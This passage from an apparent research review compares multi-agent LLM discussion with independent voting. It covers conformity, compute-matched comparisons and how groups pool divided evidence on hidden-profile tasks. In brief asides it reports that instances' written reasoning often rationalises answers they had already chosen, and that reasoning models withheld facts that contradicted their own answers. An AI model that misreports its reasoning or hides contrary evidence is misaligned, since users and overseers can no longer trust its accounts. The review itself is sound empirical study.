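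Batra and colleagues measured this loss of independence in groups of three copies of the same small open model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B). On questions where the copies initially disagreed, 94% to 99% of the groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with about 36% when the copies reconsidered alone. The formula for the effective number of votes gives 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes for three copies that had discussed a question, and 1.70 to 2.10 for three that had reconsidered alone. The range for discussion implies a correlation of at least 0.9 between the copies' scores.

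Most of this agreement formed around an answer that would have won the vote anyway. When groups began split two to one and were unanimous after three rounds, they chose the initial majority's answer on 73% to 83% of the questions.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that five copies of Llama-3.1-8B were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of MMLU-Pro questions after discussion, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because discussion makes all unanimity more common, whether the answer is right or wrong. Still, anyone who accepts unanimous answers and sends only disputed ones to a human reviewer would miss many more errors after discussion. Recording the votes from before the discussion preserves the initial disagreements and requires no extra model calls.

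The reasons that instances give for changing their answers can also be misleading. Batra and colleagues made instances choose an answer after reading their peers' responses but before writing any reasoning. Among the instances that went on to change their answers, 49% to 65% already chose the new answer, compared with 13% to 35% when instances changed their answers without peers. In many cases, then, the written reasoning justified an answer that the instance would already have chosen.

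Instances may also respond to their peers' reasoning, not only to how many peers agree. With Qwen, a peer's reasoning without its final-answer line shifted the model's preference about twice as much as the final answer alone, though the reasoning may have made the answer obvious. Accuracy changed little and, if anything, improved, so Batra and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against trusting agreement than against holding the discussion.

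### Yielding too much and too little

Discussion does not always produce conformity. Qian had committees of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions about politics and society, with members such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-27B. Each member first chose an answer alone, then replied to the others over several turns and stated its current choice each time. The final choice matched the first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, whether the members were copies of one model or came from different developers.

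Members' comments on one another's arguments changed much more. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when the prompt asked them to seek common ground, but in only 10% to 19% when it asked them to test each position and avoid easy agreement. In two-member debates, however, they changed their choice on just 4% to 5% of turns. In one exchange, both models completely disagreed with the claim that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. One challenged the other's reasons, and the second conceded the points but kept its answer.

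These questions have no correct answers, so a member that keeps its choice is not necessarily being stubborn. Members also agreed with most of what they read even without instructions about tone, and a member has little reason to switch when its peer already shares its view. Qian's results therefore do not contradict those of Batra and colleagues, who studied questions on which instances had disagreed. They do show that members can raise many objections without any of them changing position.

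An instance can be both too yielding and too stubborn in the same discussion. It may adopt the majority's answer after one round and then defend it against a later, correct objection. The behaviour of Batra and colleagues' groups is consistent with this pattern, as they converged quickly and then rarely changed their answers. Models also favour text they take to be their own. When the researchers labelled a peer's response as the instance's own earlier one, without changing the wording, the instance's odds of choosing that answer rose two- to fourfold. Chen, Niu and colleagues argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2026) that discussion aimed at consensus filters out informative disagreement too early, leaving little to prompt a correction.

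Making instances generally more or less willing to change their minds would not solve both problems. In the two-rate model, rates of u = 0.3 and v = 0.1 give the same threshold, 0.75, as rates of 0.06 and 0.02. The group with the lower rates moves towards that threshold more slowly. From an accuracy of 0.85, it loses 0.8 percentage points in the first round instead of four, and from 0.60 it gains 1.2 points instead of six. To raise the threshold, instances must get better at telling good objections from bad ones, so that u rises relative to v.

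## Does discussion win at equal cost?

A discussion uses more computation than the vote it starts from, and using the extra computation for a larger vote might work better. Whether a study finds that discussion helps can therefore depend on the baseline. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, for example, discussion on average beat a single instance but lost to a vote among the same five instances.

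Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a rule for reading such comparisons. A comparison shows that discussion adds something only if discussion beats a baseline without communication that used at least as much of the resource in question. It shows that discussion adds nothing if a baseline using no more of that resource did as well. The result is inconclusive if discussion beats a vote that used less of the resource or loses to one that used more.

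### Converting a discussion into samples

Suppose a prompt has c tokens and an answer has ℓ, so that one independent sample costs c + ℓ. A discussion among K instances over T rounds, counting the independent answers as the first round, produces KT answers. From the second round on, each instance also reads the K − 1 answers that its peers gave in the previous round, which adds (T − 1) · K · (K − 1) · ℓ tokens in total. Dividing the whole cost by c + ℓ gives the number of independent samples that would use as many tokens:

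equivalent samples = KT + (T − 1) · K · (K − 1) · r, where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ)

If answers make up half of a sample's tokens, r is 0.5. When five instances answer, read one another's answers once and answer again, they generate 10 samples and read 20 answers, which uses as many tokens as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 samples. A study that compares this discussion with a vote of five therefore gives the discussion four times as many tokens.

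Compute use grows faster if instances reread the whole transcript every round. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for that case is KT + ½K²T(T − 1)r. With five instances and five rounds, the formula gives 150 samples, compared with 65 when instances read only the previous round.

Counting every token equally is one choice among several. A model processes the tokens it reads in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time, so reading is faster. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, estimate run time from the arithmetic a model performs and the time it takes to move its weights out of memory. With their hardware figures, writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one. The five-instance, two-round discussion then has three different prices:

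| Measure of cost | Independent samples of equal cost |
|---|---|
| Written tokens only | 10 |
| Estimated run time | 11.5 |
| All tokens, read and written | 20 |

None of these measures includes waiting time. A program can request all the votes at once, but each round of discussion can start only after the previous one ends.

Reading also takes up room. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study models that must fit the question, their peers' answers and their own reasoning into one window of fixed size. They find that an instance's accuracy follows an S-shaped curve: it is near zero when there is too little room to finish a solution, then rises steeply and levels off. Take an invented window of 2,000 tokens, of which the question needs 200 and each peer's answer 300. With a curve of their type that levels off at 80%, the results might be:

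| Instances | Tokens left for reasoning | Accuracy of each instance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 79.8% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 79.0% |
| 4 | 900 | 77.0% |
| 5 | 600 | 66.8% |
| 6 | 300 | 19.2% |

Adding a fourth instance to the discussion does little harm, but adding a sixth severely hurts the group's performance. Each independent voter would keep all 1,800 tokens regardless of group size. Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models, including Qwen2.5-7B, on four reasoning tasks. Voting matched or beat discussion in 93% of 980 combinations of context window and group size, while discussion was significantly better in 0.5%. Voting's advantage was largest in small windows and nearly disappeared in a large one, so the results mainly caution against discussion when the window is small.

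### A second try without peers

Even when a vote and a discussion use the same number of tokens, only the discussion lets members answer more than once. Hao and colleagues controlled for this in an experiment with GPT-4o. Each instance answered the disputed questions again under three separate conditions: without any peer information, after seeing only its peers' answers, and after seeing those answers with full reasoning.

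Instances changed 37.0% of their answers without peers, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Accuracy and cost over all 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions were as follows.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 75.13% | 700 |
| First vote of five | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after reconsidering alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
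| Vote after seeing peers' full reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full discussion did no better than reconsidering alone and used 57% more tokens. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is −0.59 to +0.59 points, so any benefit from peers in this setting is likely small.

Among the instances that were wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 49.2% had no peer with the correct answer, and only 11.3% had a majority of correct peers. Hao and colleagues also constructed sets of four peer answers for 250 questions that an instance had got wrong. The instance ended up with the correct answer 5.6% of the time when no peer gave it, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did. A single correct peer had little effect, although that is the case in which improving on a vote matters most. However, the peers in this experiment gave only their answers and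 could not argue for them.

How often a model changes its answers without seeing those of its peers depends heavily on the prompt and the model. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% without peers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Copies of Qwen3-Plus could therefore change many of their answers during a discussion even if none was influenced by the others.

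*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also compares discussion with isolated self-correction, using three models. On MMLU-Hard, self-correction did as well as or better than discussion for all three. In both experiments, each discussion was between copies of a single model, and Hao and colleagues tested only one round of exchange.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results for 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies and sorted the comparisons by baseline. The differences below are the multi-agent system's accuracy minus the baseline's.

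| Baseline | Comparisons | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from one instance | 358 | −3.2 points |
| Several samples, resources not matched | 360 | −5.1 points |
| A baseline with a matched resource or shared limit | 114 | −1.2 points |
| The last two groups together | 474 | −4.2 points |

The system failed to beat the baseline in 74% of the 474 comparisons with sampled or matched baselines. For 318 configurations, the studies reported both a single answer and a sampled baseline. The system beat the single answer in 123 of these, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline. Most of those 53 wins over the single answer were within the range of chance.

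The average of −4.2 points is a poor estimate of the effect of peer discussion. Many of the configurations are workflows with planners, assigned roles or tools, and six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical examinations of multi-agent systems. The study by Zhang and colleagues supplies 180 of the 516 configurations, and the average without it is −2.9 points. The matched-resource figure comes from only two studies. The audit is more useful as evidence that changing the baseline often removes a reported gain.

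Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also directly compared discussion with voting on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. Three rounds of discussion among five copies scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote of 16 samples scored about 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference of −1.5 points has a 95% interval from −6.5 to +3.5, which rules out a large advantage for discussion but not a small one. Stopping after the five copies' first vote would have saved 78% of the discussion's tokens at an estimated loss of 0.8 points, which is also well within the margin of error.

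One condition replaced every peer message with text of similar length about a different question. Instances that read this text scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points below those in the real discussion, and used about the same number of tokens. In a mixture-of-agents, one call reads the proposed answers and writes the final one. This method scored 7.2 points below a vote that used an equal number of tokens (interval −11.8 to −2.8).

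### A result in favour of discussion

Wunderlich and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. They varied the number of instances, rounds and samples, then looked for the most accurate method at each level of estimated run time. These were the best results of each method within about 20 times the cost of a single answer:

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
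|---|---|---|
| One instance | – | 64.3% |
| Voting | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Discussion | 4 instances, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Each percentage has a 95% margin of error of nearly three points. The margin on the difference between two methods is probably smaller, because all methods answered the same questions, and it depends on how many questions only one of the two got right. Discussion leads voting by 13 questions, which would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 45 such questions out of 1,000. Mixture-of-agents leads by 27, which would be significant with up to about 190. Discussion's lead could therefore easily be chance, while the mixture-of-agents lead may well be real.

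The way Wunderlich and colleagues chose settings also favours the more adjustable methods. They tested 34 configurations and picked each method's best using the same questions on which they reported its accuracy. Discussion and mixture-of-agents had more chances to score high by luck because they have two numbers to vary, while voting has one. Testing the chosen configurations on new questions would remove this advantage.

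Other scores in the study support this result. Self-refinement, in which one instance repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer, scored below a single ordinary answer. Reconsidering alone did not help this model, so any gain from discussion would have to come from the other instances. The study did not, however, have several instances reconsider alone and then vote, as Hao and colleagues did. A small mixture-of-agents with three proposers and one final call scored 70.1%, 1.4 points above the ten-sample vote. Its four calls used no more compute than seven samples, even if input tokens count as much as output tokens.

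Wunderlich and colleagues still recommend voting when the budget is no more than about three times the cost of a single answer. They also found that adding instances improved discussion up to a total of four, but adding rounds did not reliably help.

### Where the studies disagree

Ferreira and colleagues also compared the two methods, using 23 open-weight models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three instances discussed each question for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the vote used nine independent samples. Discussion scored 91.2% on GSM8K against 91.0% for the vote, 76.5% on MMLU against 76.8%, and 78.3% on CommonsenseQA against 80.6%. Discussion also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because instances kept rereading the transcript. The vote did about as well with far fewer tokens, which is good evidence against an advantage for discussion on these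 tests.

The main comparisons of plain discussion held different things equal:

| Study | Model | Held equal | Discussion minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Number of tries per instance | 0.0 points |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 open-weight models | Number of answers | −0.4 points |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Llama 3.1 8B | All tokens | −1.5 points |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Estimated run time | +1.3 points |

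Task difficulty cannot explain the whole pattern, because three of the four studies used MMLU-Pro. Wunderlich and colleagues found that extra computation helped most on hard questions, with accuracy rising by 9.0 points on questions the model usually got wrong, compared with 2.2 points on those it usually got right. But these figures average over all their methods, including voting, so they do not show that discussion in particular helps with hard questions.

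Measuring cost in tokens rather than run time would probably have changed the result little. If answers make up half of a sample's tokens, the discussion in Wunderlich et al. takes about as much run time as 9 samples and as many tokens as 14 to 16. Matching it on tokens would therefore give the vote a few more samples than the ten it had, but voting had already levelled off at around ten.

Chance and the choice of settings are enough to explain why the four results for plain discussion disagree. A true effect of zero, or of one point in either direction, would fit all of them reasonably well. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) similarly found that, for open-weight models, discussion beat voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

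Small tests can also produce much larger false gains. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared ways of coordinating agents in two runs with different random seeds. The differences ranged from −3 to +18 points, and the largest did not recur in the second run. With both runs combined (200 paired results), no difference was statistically significant.

The results for mixture-of-agents are harder to reconcile. One study found a gain of 2.7 points and the other a loss of 7.2, a difference that is probably too large to be due to chance. A 70B model may be better than an 8B model at picking the right answer from several proposals. The studies also scored answers differently. Wunderlich and colleagues asked the model for its final choice and took the option to which it gave the highest probability, so every response yielded an answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted unreadable and cut-off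 answers as wrong. This could lower the score of a system that depends on one final call more than the score of a vote, which can still be correct when a few answers are unreadable. Neither study tested these explanations.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

None of these equal-cost tests of plain discussion used a leading model from 2026. The closest evidence on more capable models is in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which compared a five-sample vote with six systems that design multi-agent workflows automatically, some of which include discussion. The comparison used GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult science and mathematics questions, software repairs and web research.

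The vote usually matched or beat the workflows, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The workflows showed clear gains only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Perhaps complex coordination is worthwhile only when a capable model faces problems it often gets wrong. But the workflows used far more computation than the vote, so these gains do not show an advantage at equal cost.

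Copies of a capable model may also have less to discuss because they disagree less often. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,048 of the 4,900 questions, while copies of Qwen3-Plus disagreed on 337 and copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on only 141. If the DeepSeek copies discussed only their disagreements and resolved every one correctly, the group's accuracy could rise by at most 2.9 percentage points. Harder questions or a higher temperature would produce more disagreement.

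Choosing a better model can matter more than choosing between discussion and voting. A five-sample vote with GPT-5 reliably beat the most elaborate workflows built on GPT-4o, using less than half the tokens. On MMLU-Pro, every method that Wunderlich and colleagues tried with Llama 3.1 8B scored below 53%, while the 70B version scored 64.3% with a single answer per question.

On tasks that require many actions, such as browsing the web, voting on final answers is less natural because each instance takes its own path. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, each with the same tools and computational budget. Agents that communicated directly did 9.2% better than a single agent at web navigation. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous ones, every multi-agent arrangement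 did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The largest loss came when agents worked independently and the system combined their outputs, so removing communication did not prevent the loss.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results, so this threshold is a rough guide.

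A stronger model can also read the answers of weaker ones, as in *Debate, Not Voting* (2026). Three specialised programs converted pictures of molecules into chemical structures, and a Claude model decided between their outputs. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 61.9% of the molecules, 9.2 points more than a vote among the programs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 59.7%. These gains are large, but the arbiter added knowledge and computation that the vote lacked, so they support using a capable arbiter rather than having equal models discuss.

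### Voting or consensus as the final rule

After discussing a question, instances need a rule for settling on an answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven rules while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. Three instances of Llama 3 8B, each playing a different expert, discussed questions from six datasets. Under the three consensus rules, they talked until enough of them agreed on one answer. Under the four voting rules, they discussed for at least three rounds and then voted on the proposed answers. The averages below exclude approval voting, which lets instances support any number of answers. It failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the instances often approved every answer.

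| Dataset | One instance | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 54.0 | 51.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 36.0 | 31.1 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 43.6 | 56.7 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 28.4 | 54.8 |

Consensus was ahead by an average of 2.8 points on the three knowledge tests. Voting was ahead by an average of 13.2 points on the other three, with nearly all of that advantage coming from SQuAD and MuSR. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus catches individual factual errors through repeated checks, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open. The explanation for voting fits StrategyQA poorly, since the two kinds of rule tied there. On SQuAD, voting did better on questions that the passage answers, and consensus did better on questions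 that it does not. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, an earlier thesis (Kaesberg, 2024), also tested giving the decision to a single judge, which worked better on logic tasks than on knowledge tasks.

These comparisons do not hold compute equal, because groups that voted took 3.38 rounds on average and groups that sought consensus took 1.42. The members also talked before voting, so their votes were not independent. On StrategyQA, Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly with more rounds of discussion before the vote and rose slightly with more instances.

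Having every instance draft its own solution before reading anyone else's raised scores by up to 3.3%, and restricting communication during later revisions raised them by up to 7.4%. Both changes were meant to keep the instances' ideas separate for longer. The standard discussion protocol already includes independent first drafts.

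## When participants hold different evidence

In most of the experiments so far, every instance had the same evidence. Discussion can help more when instances know different things, because it lets them combine facts that would be lost in a vote that counts only their conclusions.

### What a message can add

The argument uses a quantity called mutual information, written I(Y; C), which measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero if C is no help, and one bit if C settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a model has read, and M a message that it writes from C. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that

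I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

A message contains at most the evidence in the original material, and may lose some of it. Random sampling does not change this, because the random draws are unrelated to the answer.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the inequality to argue for one model instead of a team. A reader who holds C could write the messages M and apply any rule that answers from them, so the lowest error rate achievable from C is never higher than the lowest achievable from M.

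In a peer discussion, members can still see the question while they read one another's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a result that covers this case. Let Y be the answer, X₀ the evidence that everyone has, and X₁ to X_K the private evidence of the K members. If the private evidence adds no information about Y once X₀ is known, or I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X₀) = 0, then the transcript adds none either, however long the discussion lasts. Copies that read the same prompt always meet this condition because they have no private evidence.

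Both results describe an ideal reader who extracts all the information in a text, which real models do not do. The number 8,051 determines its factors, so the message "83 × 97" adds no information in this sense, but it saves the reader from searching for them. More samples, longer reasoning and discussion are all ways of getting more out of the same evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the theorem does not establish which of them works best with the same compute.

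Tran and Kiela compared one instance with several multi-agent designs, all using the same total number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before its final answer. In their debate design, two instances answered and criticised each other's answers, then a further model call gave the final answer. Each question required several facts about the world to answer. Accuracy, averaged over four models and two sets of questions, was as follows.

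| Thinking tokens | One instance | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens was too small for either system to reason usefully. From 500 tokens on, the single instance scored slightly higher, but the gap nearly closed at the largest budgets. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, scoring 47.0% with debate and 41.9% alone on the harder set with 5,000 tokens. Single calls to the Gemini models tended to stop reasoning well short of their budget, which may explain part of that difference.

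In a second experiment, random tokens replaced part of the text that the models read. When 30% was replaced, a single instance beat a pipeline in which each instance solved one step and passed its result on. At 70%, the pipeline was clearly better. Both systems read damaged text, so the pipeline probably had no more information than the single instance but used it better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not change which system did better.

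### Three members with one bit each

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a small example in which private evidence matters a great deal. Each of three members sees the result of one fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. Someone who knows only one or two of the results can only guess, because the unseen tosses are as likely to make the total odd as even, but someone who knows all three can work out the answer.

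If the members guess, each is right half the time, and so is their majority. If they agree in advance that whoever sees a 0 votes "odd" and whoever sees a 1 votes "even", the majority is right 75% of the time. No plan for a majority vote does better. But if each member announces its bit, everyone knows the answer after one exchange.

Members might instead exchange only their conclusions. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior beliefs and take turns stating how probable they think something is. They always end up agreeing, but not always on the probability they would have reached by sharing their evidence. In the coin example, every member says 50% whichever bit it holds, so they agree immediately without learning anything about each other's bits.

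Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such failures are rare, and that a single exchange of beliefs almost always leads to the same result as pooling the evidence. Suppose everyone knows that each coin comes up 1 with probability 0.6. A member who sees a 0 now gives "odd" a probability of 0.48, and one who sees a 1 gives it 0.52. The members can work out each other's bits from these probabilities, and so find the answer. If they voted on the same beliefs instead, each member would be right 52% of the time, but the majority would be right only when all three bits matched, which happens 28% of the time.

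To learn from each other's conclusions in this way, reasoners must state exact probabilities and know which evidence would have led the other to each probability. Instances in a typical discussion state an answer without a probability, or with an unreliable one. They are more likely to pool their evidence if they state the facts behind their answers.

### Hidden profiles in human groups

Psychologists test whether groups pool their facts with a task called a hidden profile. The facts that everyone knows favour a wrong or inferior option, and the facts that reveal the best one are divided among the members. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had the most good qualities. In one version, the researchers divided the facts so that each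 member read a description that favoured candidate B:

| Candidate | Facts | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| A | Read by each member | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | All | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| B | Read by each member | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Every fact was in at least one member's description, and the researchers warned all participants that others might know things they did not. When every member read all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose A, compared with 18% of 38 groups when the facts were divided. The seven groups that chose A with divided facts all happened to include at least two members who already preferred it.

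Groups usually chose the candidate with the most support at the start, so an immediate vote would have given much the same result. In the version shown in the table, discussion even moved individual opinion the wrong way. Support for A fell from 25% to 20%, and support for B rose from 61% to 75%.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. If each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability 0.3, a fact known to all four comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, compared with 0.3 for a fact known to only one. People also tend to recall and mention facts that support their current preference. After the discussions with divided facts, participants remembered more of the winner's good qualities than before, although most had already read about them.

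Later studies found the same pattern. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups discussed common facts much more than unique ones. Groups whose members held different facts were also less likely to find the correct solution than groups whose members each had all the facts. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups with shared goals and financial incentives still chose the inferior option most of the time.

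Mentioning facts that only one participant has does seem to help. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much of the unshared information they discussed.

### Hidden profiles for language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles. In one task, four members choose where to evacuate a town. They all know that one destination has hotels and supplies and is across a bridge, and that another has shelter and volunteers and is beyond a tunnel. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the third, North Hill. One member also knows that the river is just below the bridge,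 and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has blocked the truck. Each pair of facts rules out one destination, so the best choice is North Hill, which can still be reached by road.

The researchers gave three such tasks to people and to copies of GPT-4.1. The figures are individual accuracy:

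| Participants | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Accuracy was lower when the facts were divided among participants than when one participant had them all, and discussion closed about half of that gap for people and a third of it for GPT-4.1. Over the full benchmark, 15 models averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, against 80.7% for a single instance with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1% after discussion, and GPT-5 Nano did not improve. Li and colleagues kept generated tasks only if GPT-4.1 usually failed them with divided facts and usually solved them with all the facts, so the low accuracy before discussion is not itself a finding.

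The models could use the missing facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made each instance's first message include everything it knew, which raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Merely telling GPT-4.1 to share all its information was less effective, bringing its score to 46.7% on the three original tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 80.0% on the 18 tasks with a less demanding procedure, in which each instance spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence and voted.

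Models with stronger reasoning may still withhold evidence. Mansuri and colleagues tested their model of withheld dissent on hidden profiles and found that reasoning models tended to share facts that supported their own answer and keep contrary facts private.

Independent voting is bound to do badly on a hidden profile, so a discussion can beat the vote without successfully pooling the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran 200 four-option tasks with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the copies saw the same four criteria favouring a decoy, but each saw only two of the six favouring the correct option.

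| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote of 30 samples | 1.0% |
| Vote of five | 7.7% |
| Discussion | 18.2% |
| Discussion with irrelevant messages | 24.8% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| One instance with all the evidence | 92.5% |

The larger vote did worse because it settled more firmly on the decoy. Discussion beat both votes, but irrelevant messages from other tasks produced a higher score than real ones. The irrelevant messages seem to have helped by distracting instances from the decoy. When an instance and its four peers all favoured the decoy, it switched 4% of the time after reading their real messages and 63% of the time after reading irrelevant ones. Every instance mentioned all its private criteria in only 6% of the tasks. The discussion used about 30 times as many tokens as the single instance that had all the evidence.

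### Exchanging facts instead of opinions

Newer models do better, especially when the procedure makes them exchange facts. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested groups of four copies of Qwen3.8-27B on HiddenBench. For each group, they calculated how many independent instances would write the same number of tokens, and how often at least one of those instances would be right if each had only one member's share of the facts. No vote or judge that picks among those instances' answers can be right more often than that.

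| Procedure | Group accuracy | Equivalent number of instances | At least one of them right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% |
| Debate, three rounds, told that facts are divided | 84.1% | 11.1 | 73.2% |
| Facts shared together with comments | 88.1% | 7.9 | 69.1% |
| Private facts forwarded | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% |

Forwarding facts was the most accurate of these procedures and used the least compute. It scored 31 points higher than the last column, which is strong evidence that communication helps. It also did about as well as a single instance with all the facts and an equal budget, which scored 94.2%.

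He and colleagues suggest that comments can mislead even a member who has every fact. But a version that combined comments with forwarded facts scored 97.2%, so comments may do little harm once members have the facts.

The advantage disappeared when all instances had the same evidence. He et al. tested debate, a shared message board and a coordinator that delegated subtasks, using copies of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on six benchmarks with shared information. None of the three beat a vote that used as many tokens. A message board did beat the vote when a larger model chose among the members' answers, but the larger model had abilities that the voters lacked.

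Models can also learn to pool facts. He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on messages from its own group discussions, keeping only those that passed automatic checks, such as whether a member's first message covered its private facts. Over five generations of training, group accuracy on 200 hidden profiles rose from 50.9% to 88.6%, while the compute each group used fell from the equivalent of 13.9 independent instances to 7.9. Accuracy for an instance working alone stayed below 18%, so the improvement came from combining facts. The final group accuracy is somewhat inflated because the researchers had used the same 200 tasks to choose between versions of the model.

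### Giving one instance all the evidence

Human colleagues cannot give one person everything they know, but software can often put every instance's evidence into a single prompt. The results above suggest doing so whenever possible, because it usually gives much higher accuracy than ordinary discussion and costs less.

The same holds for more realistic material. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks made from contracts, tax cases, company filings, medical papers and computer code. Each task has a set of facts that together determine the decision, and every fact in the set is needed. The study compared one model that received all these facts with a team in which each member held one and a coordinator questioned the members before deciding. Averaged over eight models, dividing the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours the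 single model, because it includes only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts.

Success fell by another 19.9 points when members received source documents and had to find the facts themselves. This is closer to most real work, where nobody labels the facts that matter. The procedure that forwards private facts avoids this difficulty because it specifies in advance what each member should send.

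Members who have nothing relevant to contribute can make a group's decisions much less accurate. On 44 tax problems, Park and colleagues included members who had source documents but none of the necessary facts. The final decision was right 21.2% of the time when the decision-maker read everyone's messages, and 68.9% when the researchers deleted those members' messages. The necessary facts were equally available in both cases. The extra messages may have distracted or misled the decision-maker, or made the transcript too long.

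Sometimes there is too much evidence to fit in one prompt. He and colleagues tested this with a task called DocSweep, whose answer is spread over more documents than one instance can read. Four copies of Qwen3.8-27B that organised themselves often opened the same documents and scored 20.0%, slightly better than a vote. When three copies each read a different part of the collection and a fourth combined their findings, accuracy was 93.0%. At the same cost, the chance that at least one independent instance would be right was only about 17%. Almost all of this gain came from dividing up the reading, which required no debate.

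Privacy can also prevent participants from sharing evidence. Two hospitals, for example, may be unable to exchange patient records but free to exchange a finding drawn from them. A short message can be as good as full access if it contains what the decision depends on, as a single bit does in the coin example. Choosing that message is difficult because each hospital must recognise what the other needs without seeing the other's records.

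## When participants are different models

Different models might fill gaps in one another's knowledge, which copies of one model can't do because they share the same gaps. But if different models make different mistakes, a plain vote among them also improves, so the benefit of discussion should be measured against a vote among the same mix of models.

### What copies have to tell one another

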